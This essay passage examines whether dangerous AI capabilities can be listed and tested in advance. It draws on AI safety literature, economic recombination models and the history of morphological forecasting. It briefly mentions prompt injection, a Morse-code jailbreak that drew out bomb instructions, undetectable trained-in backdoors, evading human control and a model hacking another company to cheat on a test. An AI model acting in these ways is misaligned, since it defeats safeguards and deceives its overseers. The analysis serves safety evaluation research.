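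Still, testers have to know which results to measure. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, became popular refrigerants in the 1930s partly because they passed the obvious safety tests: they were neither flammable nor very toxic. Chemists didn't realise until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Before then, people had no reason to measure this harm because they didn't understand it. An earlier version of the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions ozone depletion as a debate in which structured methods for assessing future risks were crucial, but those methods could help only after someone had thought of the danger.

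New combinations are also hard to distinguish from new concepts. A wheel is a disc that turns around a rod, which makes it sound like a combination of old elements. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read, seemed new when language models became popular, but it resembles older attacks in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command. After a surprise, people can usually describe it in familiar words. This makes the reply about combinations look stronger than it is, because people can know all the words without having thought to put them together.

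### Capabilities that developers did not expect

The third argument comes from experience with AI. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, describe an "unexpected capabilities problem". They argue that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and escape detection, both during development and after release. They have several reasons:

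- Specific abilities sometimes improve suddenly even though a model's overall error rate falls smoothly. Their examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although they note that researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real.
- A general-purpose model could be good at so many tasks that it is "nearly impossible" to test them all.
- People improve models after release. They train them further on specialised data, find better prompts, and connect them to tools such as search engines.
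- Users notice things that developers missed. For example, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, years after its release.

These are good reasons to expect surprises, but they don't all support the claim that hazards escape any list. Sudden improvement makes it hard to predict when an ability will arrive. But researchers need a set of questions in Farsi to track how well a model answers them, so if its score jumps, somebody had already thought of the ability and only the timing was unexpected. The huge number of possible tasks is a separate problem, since a list can be complete and still be too long to test.

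Improvement after release supports the argument much better. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has. A developer cannot test a model today with tools that other people will build next year. This is Kauffman's point about contexts that do not exist yet, and in software they can arrive within months.

Discoveries by users are mixed evidence that new combinations escape any list. Song and colleagues mention a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, which researchers learned only after the model's release. The combination was a surprise, but knowledge of explosives, knowledge of Morse code, and safeguards that could not handle an unusual encoding were all familiar. Anyone testing whether disguised requests would get bomb-making instructions from the model could have tried Morse code.

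Anderljung and colleagues offer a short list of dangerous capabilities themselves, covering biological and chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, cyberattacks and evading human control, but they call its entries "just a few salient possibilities". They recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release, bringing in outside experts, and repeating the assessment when significant new information appears. They also think safeguards should cope with dangers the developer does not know about. This approach is compatible with using a list, as long as nobody treats it as complete.

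### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a stronger claim. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that it is impossible to reliably foresee some capabilities of advanced AI systems before they appear. He defines the monitorability of a system $A$ as a mapping

$$M(A): I \to P(U)$$

Here $I$ is the set of inputs, $U$ is the set of potential advanced capabilities, and $P(U)$ is the set of all subsets of $U$. A perfect monitor could take any input and correctly predict which combination of capabilities would appear.

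Yampolskiy offers a wide range of considerations for his conclusion rather than deriving it from this apparent beginning of a proof. Some of the considerations are much better supported than others.

| Consideration | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Hidden backdoors | A mathematical proof that someone training a model can plant a trigger that no efficient test will find |
| Robots and rules | Impossibility results about whether an observer can always tell that a robot will obey given rules |
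| Emergent capabilities | Observations of language models, and the definition of "emergent" |
| Computational irreducibility | Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to predict some complex systems is to run them step by step |
| Uncertainty | An analogy with Heisenberg's principle in quantum physics |
| Affordances | A conjecture that a superintelligent AI would see possible actions that people cannot imagine |

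The proofs in the first two rows are not about listing capabilities. The backdoor result, by Goldwasser and colleagues, concerns a malicious trainer who makes a classifier give the wrong answer on slightly altered inputs. It shows that a model can pass every practical test and still have hidden behaviour, but not that unplanned capabilities are equally well hidden. The robot results concern a method that would always work, in any interaction with other robots or people. Even if no such method exists, people might predict a few important capabilities of one particular model.

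The rest of the case is informal. Yampolskiy writes, "By definition, emergent properties cannot be pre-detected", but we cannot learn from a definition whether a model's next dangerous capability will be emergent in this sense. He also accepts that the development of some specific capabilities may be predictable. As for irreducibility, predicting exactly what a system will do is harder than predicting what it can achieve. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong chess program's moves but can safely predict that it will win.

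Critics of emergence often argue that seemingly sudden abilities already existed in a weaker form in smaller models, so better measurements would have shown them coming. Yampolskiy correctly replies that this does not help with capabilities that nobody explicitly tests for. This is a better argument for his position than the analogy with quantum physics.

One researcher who believes that complete foresight is impossible still recommends, among other things, listing possible AI abilities and the ways each might fail. He considers this a partial remedy.

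### What this position has to show

Kauffman, MacIntyre and Anderljung and colleagues all give good reasons to expect that lists will be incomplete. But an incomplete list can still be good enough if it covers the hazards that would do the most damage. To measure this, one can weight coverage by severity. If $s_h$ is the damage that hazard $h$ would do, and $H$ and $D$ are again the real hazards and the ones that the tests would detect, then

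$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{h \in D} s_h}{\sum_{h \in H} s_h}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 hazards and the tests would detect 100 of them, so ordinary coverage is 10%. If each of those 100 would do 1,000 units of damage and each of the other 900 would do one unit, coverage weighted by damage is about 99%. If one of the 900 would instead do a million units, weighted coverage falls to about 9%.

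The case therefore depends on at least some unlisted hazards being severe, not only on there being many of them, as there are many uses for a screwdriver. A single severe omission would be enough to discredit a particular list. Showing that every list fails in a way that matters would require showing that severe hazards keep escaping even as people revise their lists to include new tools and ideas.

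Those hazards must also fall outside the broad headings that people already use. It is difficult to think of any catastrophe that would not fit under one of the six areas of society-wide risk that Wisakanto and colleagues name. Damage to the ozone layer, for example, fits under "the environment". But a heading that broad may not lead anyone to a useful test. A chemist in 1930 who had to check CFCs for environmental harm would probably not have thought of the upper atmosphere, whereas a tester looking for disguised requests could well have thought of Morse code. The case against lists is strong only if a substantial share of severe AI hazards resemble the damage from CFCs rather than the Morse code failure.

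## The case that a full list could be written but never tested

A tester who thought of trying Morse code would have had equally good reasons to try Braille, Latin, reversed spelling and hundreds of other disguises, each on many dangerous topics. According to the third position, this is normal, and even a complete list would be too long to test. Its supporters can accept that morphological analysis is good at generating candidates and still doubt that it makes anyone much safer.

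### Counting the combinations

Suppose that a list contains 20 capabilities, and that a combination is any set of one or more of them. The number of sets with exactly $k$ members is

$$\binom{20}{k} = \frac{20!}{k!\,(20-k)!}$$

Each capability is either in a set or out of it, so there are $2^{20}$ sets in all, or 1,048,575 without the empty one.

| Capabilities in the set | Sets from a list of 20 | Sets from a list of 21 |
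|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 190 | 210 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1,330 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 5,985 |
| 5 or more | 1,042,380 | 2,089,605 |
| Total | 1,048,575 | 2,097,151 |

Adding one capability more than doubles the number of possible sets, because each existing set can appear with or without it, and the new capability is also a set by itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can run 500 thorough tests of a new model. It could test all 20 capabilities, all 190 pairs and about a quarter of the triples, but no larger sets. That is about one combination in 2,100. The nine capabilities on the 2023 list form 511 sets, so 500 tests would not quite cover even those. Doubling the number of tests would make room for only about one more capability.

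The number of cases could be larger, since the danger also depends on a model's tools and users, but fewer tests could be needed because some methods cover many combinations at once.

A limit of a few hundred thorough tests is plausible because each one takes a lot of work. A model's failure to show an ability may not mean much until testers have tried many prompts, given the model tools and trained it further, all of which *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) mentions as ways to bring out a hidden ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time.

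Public benchmarks have not even covered the individual capabilities well. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmark questions with 13 capabilities relevant to the European Union's AI rules, taken one at a time rather than in pairs. Three of the 13 had no questions, and another seven had only a token number. For example, there were 31 questions on offensive hacking and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, but 9,502 on processing several types of media. Developers have their own tests for some of these capabilities, including hacking, so the public benchmarks understate how much testing goes on.

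### Weitzman's model of invention

Economists found the same arithmetic when they tried to explain where inventions come from. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared invention to crossing plant varieties at an agricultural research station to get better ones. In his model, researchers cross existing ideas in pairs, and each successful hybrid joins the stock of ideas available for further crossing.

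Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model with these symbols:

- $A$ is the stock of useful ideas.
- $C_2(A) = A(A-1)/2$ is the number of pairs they form.
- $H$ is the number of pairs that have become possible since the last period, $C_2(A_t) - C_2(A_{t-1})$.
- $Y$ is the economy's output, and $s$ is the share of it that goes to research, so researchers spend $sY/H$ on each new pair.
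- $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a pair yields a useful idea if researchers spend $x$ on it. It starts at zero and rises with spending, but with diminishing returns, and it never exceeds one.

The number of new ideas in a period is the number of new pairs times the probability that each one works:

$$\Delta A = H\,\pi\!\left(\frac{sY}{H}\right)$$

When the stock of ideas is small, researchers can afford to examine every pair properly, and the shortage of pairs holds them back. But if the stock grows at a steady rate, $H$ grows roughly with the square of $A$, much faster than output. Spending per pair therefore shrinks towards zero. For very small amounts, $\pi(x)$ is approximately $\pi'(0)\,x$, where $\pi'(0)$ is the chance of success that the first unit of spending buys. Substituting this gives

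$$\Delta A \approx H \cdot \pi'(0) \cdot \frac{sY}{H} = \pi'(0)\,sY$$

$H$ cancels out. Once there are enough pairs, having more of them makes no difference, and the number of new ideas depends only on how much people spend on research and how productive the spending is. In the long run, the economy grows at the constant rate

$$g = F\big(s_K,\; s\,L\,\pi'(0)\big)$$

where $F$ is the function that turns capital and labour into output, $s_K$ is the share of output that people invest in capital, and $L$ is the labour force. The number of possible ideas does not appear in this formula. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth is "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form."

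An essay on models of innovation, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, shows how quickly possible combinations of ideas can outgrow the capacity to test them. It starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, and supposes that 1% of pairs work. Researchers who try them all gain 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas include 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 60 more successes. A few rounds later there are 1.6 million untried pairs, and one round after that there are 153 million. If each trial costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for 21 million trials a year, so most of those 153 million pairs would go untested that year.

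The model transfers fairly well to safety testing. The stock of ideas corresponds to the list of capabilities, and the research budget to the testing budget. Once there are more combinations than the budget can cover, a longer list only lowers the share that testers have checked and does not help them find more hazards.

Testers are worse off than inventors in three ways. An inventor who skips a good combination only goes without an invention, but a tester who skips a dangerous one leaves it in a model that people will use. A useful invention also raises output, which pays for more research, while finding a hazard does not automatically pay for the next test. Finally, in Weitzman's formula, even tiny amounts of spending bring some return, but a safety test may need a minimum of effort before it can reveal anything. If so, a developer that spreads its budget thinly over a million combinations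 will find nothing, so it has to choose a few hundred and test them properly.

### How bad the worst combination could be

Weitzman counts useful ideas without distinguishing great ones from mediocre ones, but Jones (2022) does distinguish them in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. He treats ideas as recipes that can each include or leave out any of $n$ ingredients, so there are $K = 2^n$ recipes. Each recipe's productivity is an independent random draw from the same distribution, and the economy uses only the best recipe. Jones asks how fast the best recipe improves as people add ingredients.

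The answer is simplest for an exponential distribution, in which the probability that a draw exceeds $x$ is $e^{-\theta x}$. A larger $\theta$ means that high values are rarer. Among $K$ draws, the expected number above $x$ is $Ke^{-\theta x}$, and the best draw should be near the point where this number falls to one:

$$Ke^{-\theta x} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{\ln K}{\theta} = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta}\,n$$

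The best draw therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. A set of $n$ ingredients has $2^n$ subsets, so if every subset is a draw, the best one grows in proportion to $n$. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion, but makes the best recipe only twice as good. The increasing rarity of better recipes largely offsets the exponential growth in the number of recipes, and Jones uses this to explain steady economic growth.

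One can replace productivity with harm and ask about the worst combination of capabilities instead of the best recipe. Jones, Weitzman and the other economists discussed here do not do this, so it is an extrapolation from their work. The results depend heavily on the distribution of harm, which nobody appears to have measured.

Jones gives the example of daily temperatures. If they were independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the latest of $K$ days was the hottest would be $1/K$, whatever the distribution. Similarly, suppose that testers pick 500 of the 1,048,575 combinations at random and that no two combinations are equally harmful. Each untested combination then has a 1 in 501 chance of being worse than everything tested, so about 2,090 of the 1,048,075 untested combinations should be worse than the worst one found.

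How much worse they are depends on the distribution. The table below uses Jones's method, which takes the worst of $K$ combinations to be at the level that one in $K$ exceeds.

| Distribution of harm | Worst of all 1,048,575 compared with worst of 500 | Increase in the worst from a 21st capability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.7 times as bad | 3% |
| Exponential | 2.2 times as bad | 5% |
| Lognormal (the logarithm is standard normal) | 6.6 times as bad | 15% |
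| Pareto, exponent 2 | 46 times as bad | 41% |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | About 2,100 times as bad | 100% |

If harm is exponentially distributed, the third position is not very alarming. Testers who run 500 tests, covering 0.05% of the combinations, will typically find one nearly half as bad as the worst, which is probably enough warning. Extreme values are much more common in a Pareto distribution, where the probability of exceeding $x$ falls as a power of $x$, than in a normal or exponential one. If harm follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, testers would learn almost nothing about the worst case from the same 500 tests, and each new capability would double the harm in that worst case.

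Jones favours the thinner-tailed distributions partly because they fit the growth in patents, but patent growth is evidence about inventions, not harm. Testers cannot yet settle the question by measuring the worst case directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks.

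The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful. A model that can plan, hack and persuade is probably about as dangerous as one that can also write good poetry. Jones leaves correlated recipes to later research, although he expects his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly. Correlation mostly helps testers, because they can learn something about similar combinations by testing one.

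If an extra ability never made a model less dangerous, the most dangerous set would always be the full one, and nobody would have to search for it. But Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system that plans well but understands side effects badly, which a better understanding could make less dangerous. Even without such exceptions, testers would usually want to find the smallest sets of abilities that are sufficient for a harm, since those could appear in weaker models and would show which ability to restrict.

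Jones and Weitzman disagree about how much work it takes to sort through the possibilities. Jones assumes that researchers can evaluate a rapidly growing number of recipes. He defends this with a joke by the economist George Akerlof, who is said to have asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream", which people can reject without making it. Jones also mentions chess grandmasters, who often find the best move without examining billions of positions, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never even occur to an inventor.

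The third position also depends on whether experts can dismiss nearly all combinations of capabilities at a glance. If they can, a million combinations is no great problem. But a wrong dismissal is more serious for a safety tester than for an inventor. A reviewer in 2023 might well have dismissed as absurd the idea that a model would hack another company to cheat on a test.

### Prediction helps both sides

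If people cannot sort through the combinations quickly enough, AI might do it for them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, give the example of Atomwise, a company that uses deep learning to predict which molecules are worth investigating as drugs. Chemists then test the promising candidates instead of working through a huge number of compounds.

In their model, the world's stock of knowledge is $A$, and one researcher has access to $A^\phi$ of it, where $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. As knowledge grows, each researcher knows a smaller share of the total. The ideas that a researcher can reach form $Z = 2^{A^\phi}$ combinations, and the researcher makes this many discoveries per period:

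$$\beta\,\frac{Z^\theta - 1}{\theta}$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant, and $\theta$ measures how easily the researcher can find the valuable combinations. (This is not the $\theta$ in the exponential distribution.) When $\theta$ is close to zero, the formula becomes $\beta \ln Z$, so discoveries grow only in proportion to the number of ideas the researcher knows. Better prediction raises $\theta$. With 20 ideas and $\beta = 1$, a researcher makes about 14 discoveries when $\theta$ is close to zero, 30 at 0.1, 75 at 0.2 and 2,046 at 0.5.

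Agrawal and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that $\theta$ eventually falls back to zero because there will be too many combinations for any search technology to handle. If $\theta$ stayed even slightly above zero, growth in their model would eventually accelerate without limit. But even if they are right about technology as a whole, AI could be useful for finding hazards for a long time. The psychohistory essay notes that 266 ideas form as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. It also notes that the American patent office uses over 150,000 detailed categories of technology, and a list of dangerous capabilities would be far shorter than that.

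The model also implies that a developer that searches by giving each field to a separate team of specialists will tend to miss sets that mix capabilities from different fields. Suppose that a biologist and a hacker each understand ten capabilities, with none in common. Working separately, each can consider 1,024 sets, counting the empty one. Together they can consider 1,048,576, and almost all of these mix biology with hacking.

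The paper is about economic growth and does not discuss weapons, but a prediction of which combinations are dangerous is useful to anyone who wants to cause harm. An attacker also needs to find only one dangerous combination, while a tester needs to find them all. Suppose that 50 of the 1,048,575 combinations are dangerous, and that an AI system narrows the field to 5,000 candidates that include all 50. An attacker who tries 500 combinations at random from the full set has about a 2% chance of finding a dangerous one. If the attacker picks from the 5,000 candidates instead, the chance exceeds 99%. A tester who makes 500 random picks from the same candidates finds, on average, only five of the 50 dangerous combinations.

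This example is somewhat unfair to the tester, because both sides choose candidates at random. If the AI ranks the candidates and both sides start at the top, the tester checks the same 500 combinations that the attacker would try. A developer that tests before release, with the best available predictor, could then fix the problems that attackers are most likely to find. This advantage lasts only until attackers get a better predictor or make more attempts than the developer could make. The number of attempts can be very large. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition whose participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

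Prediction does not remove the need for tests. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, warn that people may not realise the gains from AI-generated hypotheses without significant investment in testing capacity. Their earlier paper, *Superhuman Science* (2022), shows that better prediction can increase or decrease the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. Better prediction would probably increase the demand for hazard testing at first, because a developer has more reason to test for 5,000 plausible dangers than for a million implausible ones.

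How well AI can predict hazards is also uncertain. *AI in Science* (Agrawal et al., 2026) describes uneven returns to AI across fields, contrasting biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where anomalies are sparse. Known cases of severe AI hazards are similarly sparse, so a system that learns from them may be good at finding similar hazards but bad at finding other kinds.

### Counting ideas without judging them

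A critic could accept all of this arithmetic but object that growth models count ideas without showing which ones matter. Weitzman's formula counts the light bulb and a slightly better paper clip as one idea each. Jones gives recipes different values, but he assigns them at random, so no one can use his model to choose which recipe to try. Similarly, knowing that there are a million sets of capabilities would not help someone much in finding the ten that are dangerous.

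The empirical support for these models is also weak. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the framework as mathematically well developed but the evidence for it as limited and often inconclusive. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) criticizes economists for largely treating combinations as a metaphor. Using data on anti-allergic drugs, Teng finds that new ingredients are worth more than new combinations of old ones.

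The objection is right that 1,048,575 is the number of combinations, not an estimate of the number of hazards. But even if only ten combinations are dangerous, testers still have to work out which ten. To cut the list to the 500 combinations they have the budget to test, they would have to discard 99.95% of it without discarding the dangerous ones. Pairwise consistency checks remove about 99% at best, which would leave about 10,500 combinations, or 21 times the budget.

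Threat models can do much better when the harm is familiar. In the earlier example of a harm that requires steps $A$ and $B$ and either $C$ or $D$, the four corresponding capabilities form 15 sets, but only two are minimal sets sufficient for the harm, $\{A, B, C\}$ and $\{A, B, D\}$. Specialists who understand the harm can identify those two without going through all 15. They cannot do this for a harm that nobody has described, the case where a complete list of combinations was supposed to help most.

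The number of tests needed also depends on the interaction order, which is the number of capabilities that must be present together for a danger to appear. If no danger requires more than two capabilities, 210 tests cover every single capability and pair on a list of 20, and 500 tests are enough for a list of 31. If some dangers require three, covering the list of 20 takes 1,350 tests, and if some require four, it takes 6,195.

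## How well systematic listing has predicted new technology

Counting combinations is only useful if the list contains the right elements. Nobody can check whether it does for AI capabilities that have not appeared yet, but people have been systematically listing possible technologies since the 1940s, and many of those technologies have had time to arrive. This record is imperfect evidence about AI, because engineers decide what to build, while AI developers do not choose a model's skills one by one. It does show how often people knew an invention's building blocks early enough to list them.

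Judging such a list requires two numbers: coverage, the share of real developments that were on the list, and precision, the share of entries that come true. Suppose a box describes 576 engines, people later build 50 new kinds of engine, and 40 of these are in the box. Its precision is only 7%, but its coverage is 80%. The low precision would frustrate a company choosing which engine to develop. Someone listing hazards would care more about coverage, although low precision would still mean testing many entries that never come true.

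### Zwicky's engines

Zwicky's work on propulsion is the best-known application of morphological analysis. His *Morphology of Propulsive Power* (1962) classified engines by six parameters. As Álvarez and Ritchey show, two of these had four values, two had three and two had two, which gives

$$4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 576$$

combinations. This box is a poor test of foresight, because jet airliners and space rockets were already flying by 1962, so many of its successes would be engines that Zwicky already knew about.

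In his 1948 lecture, Zwicky said that people had applied the method "systematically and successfully" to engines over the previous decade. He also credited the war, which had provided both the incentive and the means to build what the analysis suggested, and called this a "lucky circumstance" that contributed largely to the results. This makes it hard to tell how much the method itself contributed. A later profile in TIME's *Science* section credited Zwicky's leadership at the Aerojet company with the development of rockets that helped heavily laden bombers take off, but a good research director with a wartime budget might have developed them without using a morphological box.

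The best evidence for the method is an engine that works under water. In *The March Into Inner and Outer Space*, Zwicky (1961) recalled that his analysis of all jet engines that use chemical propellants led him to conceive several such "hydrojets" in 1943. According to an article in TIME's *Science* (1949) section, he had by then developed one for the US Navy, which presumably hoped to use it in torpedoes or against submarines. The engine resembled a ramjet, a tube whose forward motion forces air in at the front. In Zwicky's version, water entered instead and reacted with the fuel, releasing heat and hydrogen. The expanding mixture then shot out of the back.

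This is the kind of result the method should produce. Someone takes a familiar engine, changes one value from "air" to "water", and asks what fuel would make it work. The idea came several years before the report of a working engine, so it counts as a prediction. But the link between the box and the idea depends on Zwicky's own memory, 18 years later, of how he had thought of it.

He also proposed the "terrajet" in 1943, an engine that would drive a vehicle through solid ground. By his own account, nobody else had seriously considered such vehicles by 1961, 18 years later. Another of his 1943 proposals reached development within six years. Calculating the method's precision would require a dated list of everything he proposed, including the ideas he later left out of his accounts.

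Decades later, a committee of the US National Academies extended Zwicky's scheme to aircraft engines. The National Academies' *Propulsion Taxonomy* narrows down the possibilities as it goes:

| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Nine heat cycles and the fuel cell, each running continuously or in pulses | 20 |
| Remove continuous cycles that are physically impossible | 12 |
| Add three ways of pressurising the engine | 36 |
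| Add five ways of releasing energy | 180 |
| Set aside processes with too little power | 72 |
| Add the propulsion mechanisms that suit each engine | 204 |

Without any exclusions, the same parameters would give 2,400 combinations. The committee removed about 91% of them, leaving 204. It then judged that few of these seemed practical, and that only a very few deserved more than passing attention. The engineers had to use their own judgement, rather than the box, to choose those few.

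The committee also excluded batteries from the start because they seemed to need considerable development before they could power ordinary aircraft, and nuclear energy because of radiation and the weight of shielding. These exclusions are sensible when deciding what to fund, but they would be riskier in a list of hazards, since a technology that is too weak today could be strong enough in a few years, and people might forget to add it back by then.

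Zwicky also thought that scientists had used morphological thinking long before he named it. His favourite example was Michael Faraday, who looked systematically for connections between fields of physics, including electricity, magnetism, heat, optics and gravitation. Faraday found that electricity, magnetism and motion are connected. He also looked for a connection between gravitation and electromagnetism but failed to find one, and physicists still had no unified theory of the two when Zwicky gave his lecture more than a century after Faraday's discovery. A table of possible connections would have included both ideas, but Faraday could not have used it to work out which one would succeed.

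The successful case also needed three elements: a magnet, a coil of wire and motion. A magnet lying still beside a coil produces no current, but moving the magnet does, so someone who tested only magnets with wires would have found nothing.

### Boxes in other fields

Álvarez and Ritchey describe applications of the method from about 80 articles. The Norris brothers, two British engineers, used it to design the Bluebird hydroplane and cars, which set eight world speed records. In 1991, three researchers at Xerox used a morphological matrix to explain why a computer mouse works better than a head-controlled pointer. They also used it to make a checkable prediction about where designers might find something better than the mouse.

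These examples show that competent people have found the method useful, but not how often it works, because a survey of applications contains the projects that people thought worth writing about. Engineers who tried the method and learned nothing would probably not have published an article about it.

One box has a complete account of what is in each cell. Foray and Grübler (1990), in *Morphological Analysis, Diffusion and Lock-Out of Technologies*, studied how foundries cast iron and steel. Workers make a pattern in the shape of the product, pack a mould around it and pour in molten metal. The researchers described these processes with four parameters:

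- whether the foundry reuses the pattern or loses it in the process
- whether the cavity in the mould is hollow or full when the metal goes in
- whether chemical or physical forces hold the mould together
- whether the bonding method is simple or complex

The four parameters have two values each, which gives 16 combinations. A cavity can be full only if the pattern is still inside, as when molten metal vaporises a foam pattern and takes its place. A foundry cannot reuse a vaporised pattern, so a full cavity cannot be combined with a reusable pattern, which rules out four of the 16 combinations. The researchers found one more impossible combination and matched the remaining 11 to processes that already existed.

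Full coverage is weak evidence of predictive power here, because Foray and Grübler drew up the parameters after foundries had invented the processes. They intended the box as a classification, and suggested that people could use this kind of analysis to find untried combinations. This box had none, since every possible cell already contained a process. Any truly new process would have had to differ on a fifth parameter that they had not included.

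Their history of the foam process is more informative about prediction. The process spread in West Germany but remained "locked out" in France. German foundries had started early with small batches, where the new process could compete, and the experience helped them improve it until it was good enough for mass production. French foundries did not have this period of learning. The same cell in the same box therefore had different outcomes in two neighbouring countries, and the researchers needed data on markets and learning to explain why. Similarly, someone can correctly include a dangerous technique in a list of hazards and still not know whether it will remain a curiosity or become cheap and common.

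### A method that few forecasters used

In a 1976 article that Álvarez and Ritchey quote, Wissema wrote that morphological analysis was probably the least used technique in technological forecasting, although every textbook mentioned it. He suggested that this might be because the method is "a technique to structure a problem rather than solve it".

Other publications from the period fit this description. The National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971) compares eight forecasting methods, four based on judgement and four on trends. Morphological analysis is not one of them and appears only in a list of jargon that could confuse a manager. This may be partly because the study covered only exploratory methods, which work forward from the present. Hetman wrote in *Methods of Technological Forecasting* (1977) that the main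 advantage of morphological analysis was to suggest unsuspected possibilities, but that working through the combinations and using the new ideas took considerable effort.

The name "morphological analysis" has caused confusion. The section with that title in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes TRIZ, a Russian method that projects a technology's future from supposed laws of technological evolution.

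Lack of use does not prove that the method fails. Before computers, analysts had to work out the consistent combinations by hand and often made mistakes. Álvarez and Ritchey date the first dedicated software to 1995, almost 20 years after Wissema's article. They also point out that many of the boxes forecasters published around 1969 were just typologies, and that nobody had yet thought of checking every pair of values for consistency. The early forecasters were therefore judging a cruder version of the method than today's.

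Wissema did point out a real limitation. The National Research Council defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance or rate of diffusion of a technology. A morphological box lists possible inventions and some of their characteristics, but not their timing, performance or diffusion. According to *Morphological Analysis of Technologies using Multidimensional Scaling*, Robert Ayres described the method in 1969 as a technique for "identifying, indexing, counting, and parameterising" possibilities, which doesn't include predicting which one someone will build.

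### Empty cells in patent data

Yoon and Park (2005) tried to make the method more systematic. They had two complaints about ordinary morphological analysis, according to the abstract that Álvarez and Ritchey reproduce: nobody had a scientific way to choose the parameters, and it was difficult to decide which combinations deserved priority. Their solution was to let patents supply the parameters. It works roughly like this:

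1. Extract keywords from the text of the patents.
2. Group related keywords statistically to form a dictionary of the technology.
3. Use the dictionary to place each patent in a cell of the box.
4. Treat the cells without patents as opportunities, and rank them.

This reduces but does not remove the dependence on one team's imagination. Thousands of inventors have contributed to the vocabulary, but the dictionary will not include words that no inventor has used yet.

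An empty cell is also ambiguous, because the combination may be impossible, possible but useless, a good idea that nobody has had, or one that a company has already developed and kept secret. A forecaster who calls every empty cell an opportunity will be wrong about many of them. In a 2012 article that Álvarez and Ritchey also summarise, Feng and Fuhai argued that work on patents still relied largely on experts to build the boxes by hand and had few ways of evaluating future combinations.

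Researchers can test predictions of this kind on past patents. They could build a box from patents granted before 2000, rank its empty cells, and count how many of the top 100 had patents by 2020. Inventors often make small changes to existing products, so many new patents will fall in cells that differ from a crowded cell by only one value. The ranking would therefore add something only if it predicted new patents better than simply picking the neighbours of crowded cells.

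The successes described above show that morphological analysis can suggest inventions before they exist, but none comes with a count of how often it does so or how many important inventions its users missed.

### Forecasts that people have scored

Researchers have measured the accuracy of other kinds of technology forecast. Alexander Kott, writing as chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, summarises one such study in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, published in War on the Rocks. He and a co-author collected published predictions of what military technology would be like in 2020, a year that forecasters in the 1990s often chose. One prediction was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets, and another was that some tank munitions would be laser-guided. Ten experienced military technologists then judged whether the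 predictions had come true.

| What the judges assessed | Average score |
|---|---|
| All predictions: came true | 76% |
| Information technologies, such as sensing, command and cyber warfare | 87% |
| Physical technologies, such as weapons, armour and vehicles | 65% |
| All predictions: promising direction with significant progress | 89% |

Kott adds that the gap between information and physical technologies is statistically significant and that the figures are broadly similar to those other researchers have found outside the military.

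This is encouraging for people who want to list capabilities in advance. The forecasts looked 20 to 30 years ahead, much further than AI developers usually need to. The two examples also suggest that forecasters often knew the building blocks. Air forces had been dropping laser-guided bombs since the Vietnam War, so a laser-guided tank round combined a known form of guidance with a known weapon. A swarm of armed drones combines aircraft, explosives and communications, all familiar in the 1990s.

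The 76% figure measures precision, but coverage could be much lower. Suppose 76 of 100 predictions came true, but 400 important military technologies appeared during the period. Coverage would then be 19%. For hazards, coverage is more important to measure than precision. To measure it, an auditor would have to start with the technologies that mattered in 2020 and check whether anyone had predicted them.

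Safe predictions can also raise precision, just as vague entries make a list of hazards look better than it is. Information technologies scored 22 points higher than physical ones, so a list could look more accurate merely because it included more software. An overall score is hard to interpret unless the auditor compares it with the score that a simple rule, such as "current trends will continue", would have got on the same questions.

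#### When a prediction has come true

The judges also had to decide what it means for a technology to arrive. Hetman reproduces a scale with seven levels, which is a useful way to show how much room for disagreement there is. The right-hand column below applies the first six to drone swarms. (The seventh concerns future conditions that will require a new technology.)

| Level | What would have to happen |
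|---|---|
| 1. Scientific knowledge | Researchers understand how many aircraft can coordinate |
| 2. Laboratory demonstration | A few small drones coordinate indoors |
| 3. Full-scale prototype | An army tries out an armed swarm on a test range |
| 4. First operational use | A unit uses one in combat |
| 5. Wide adoption | Many armies own them |
| 6. Social consequences | Armies change how they fight, or governments negotiate a treaty |

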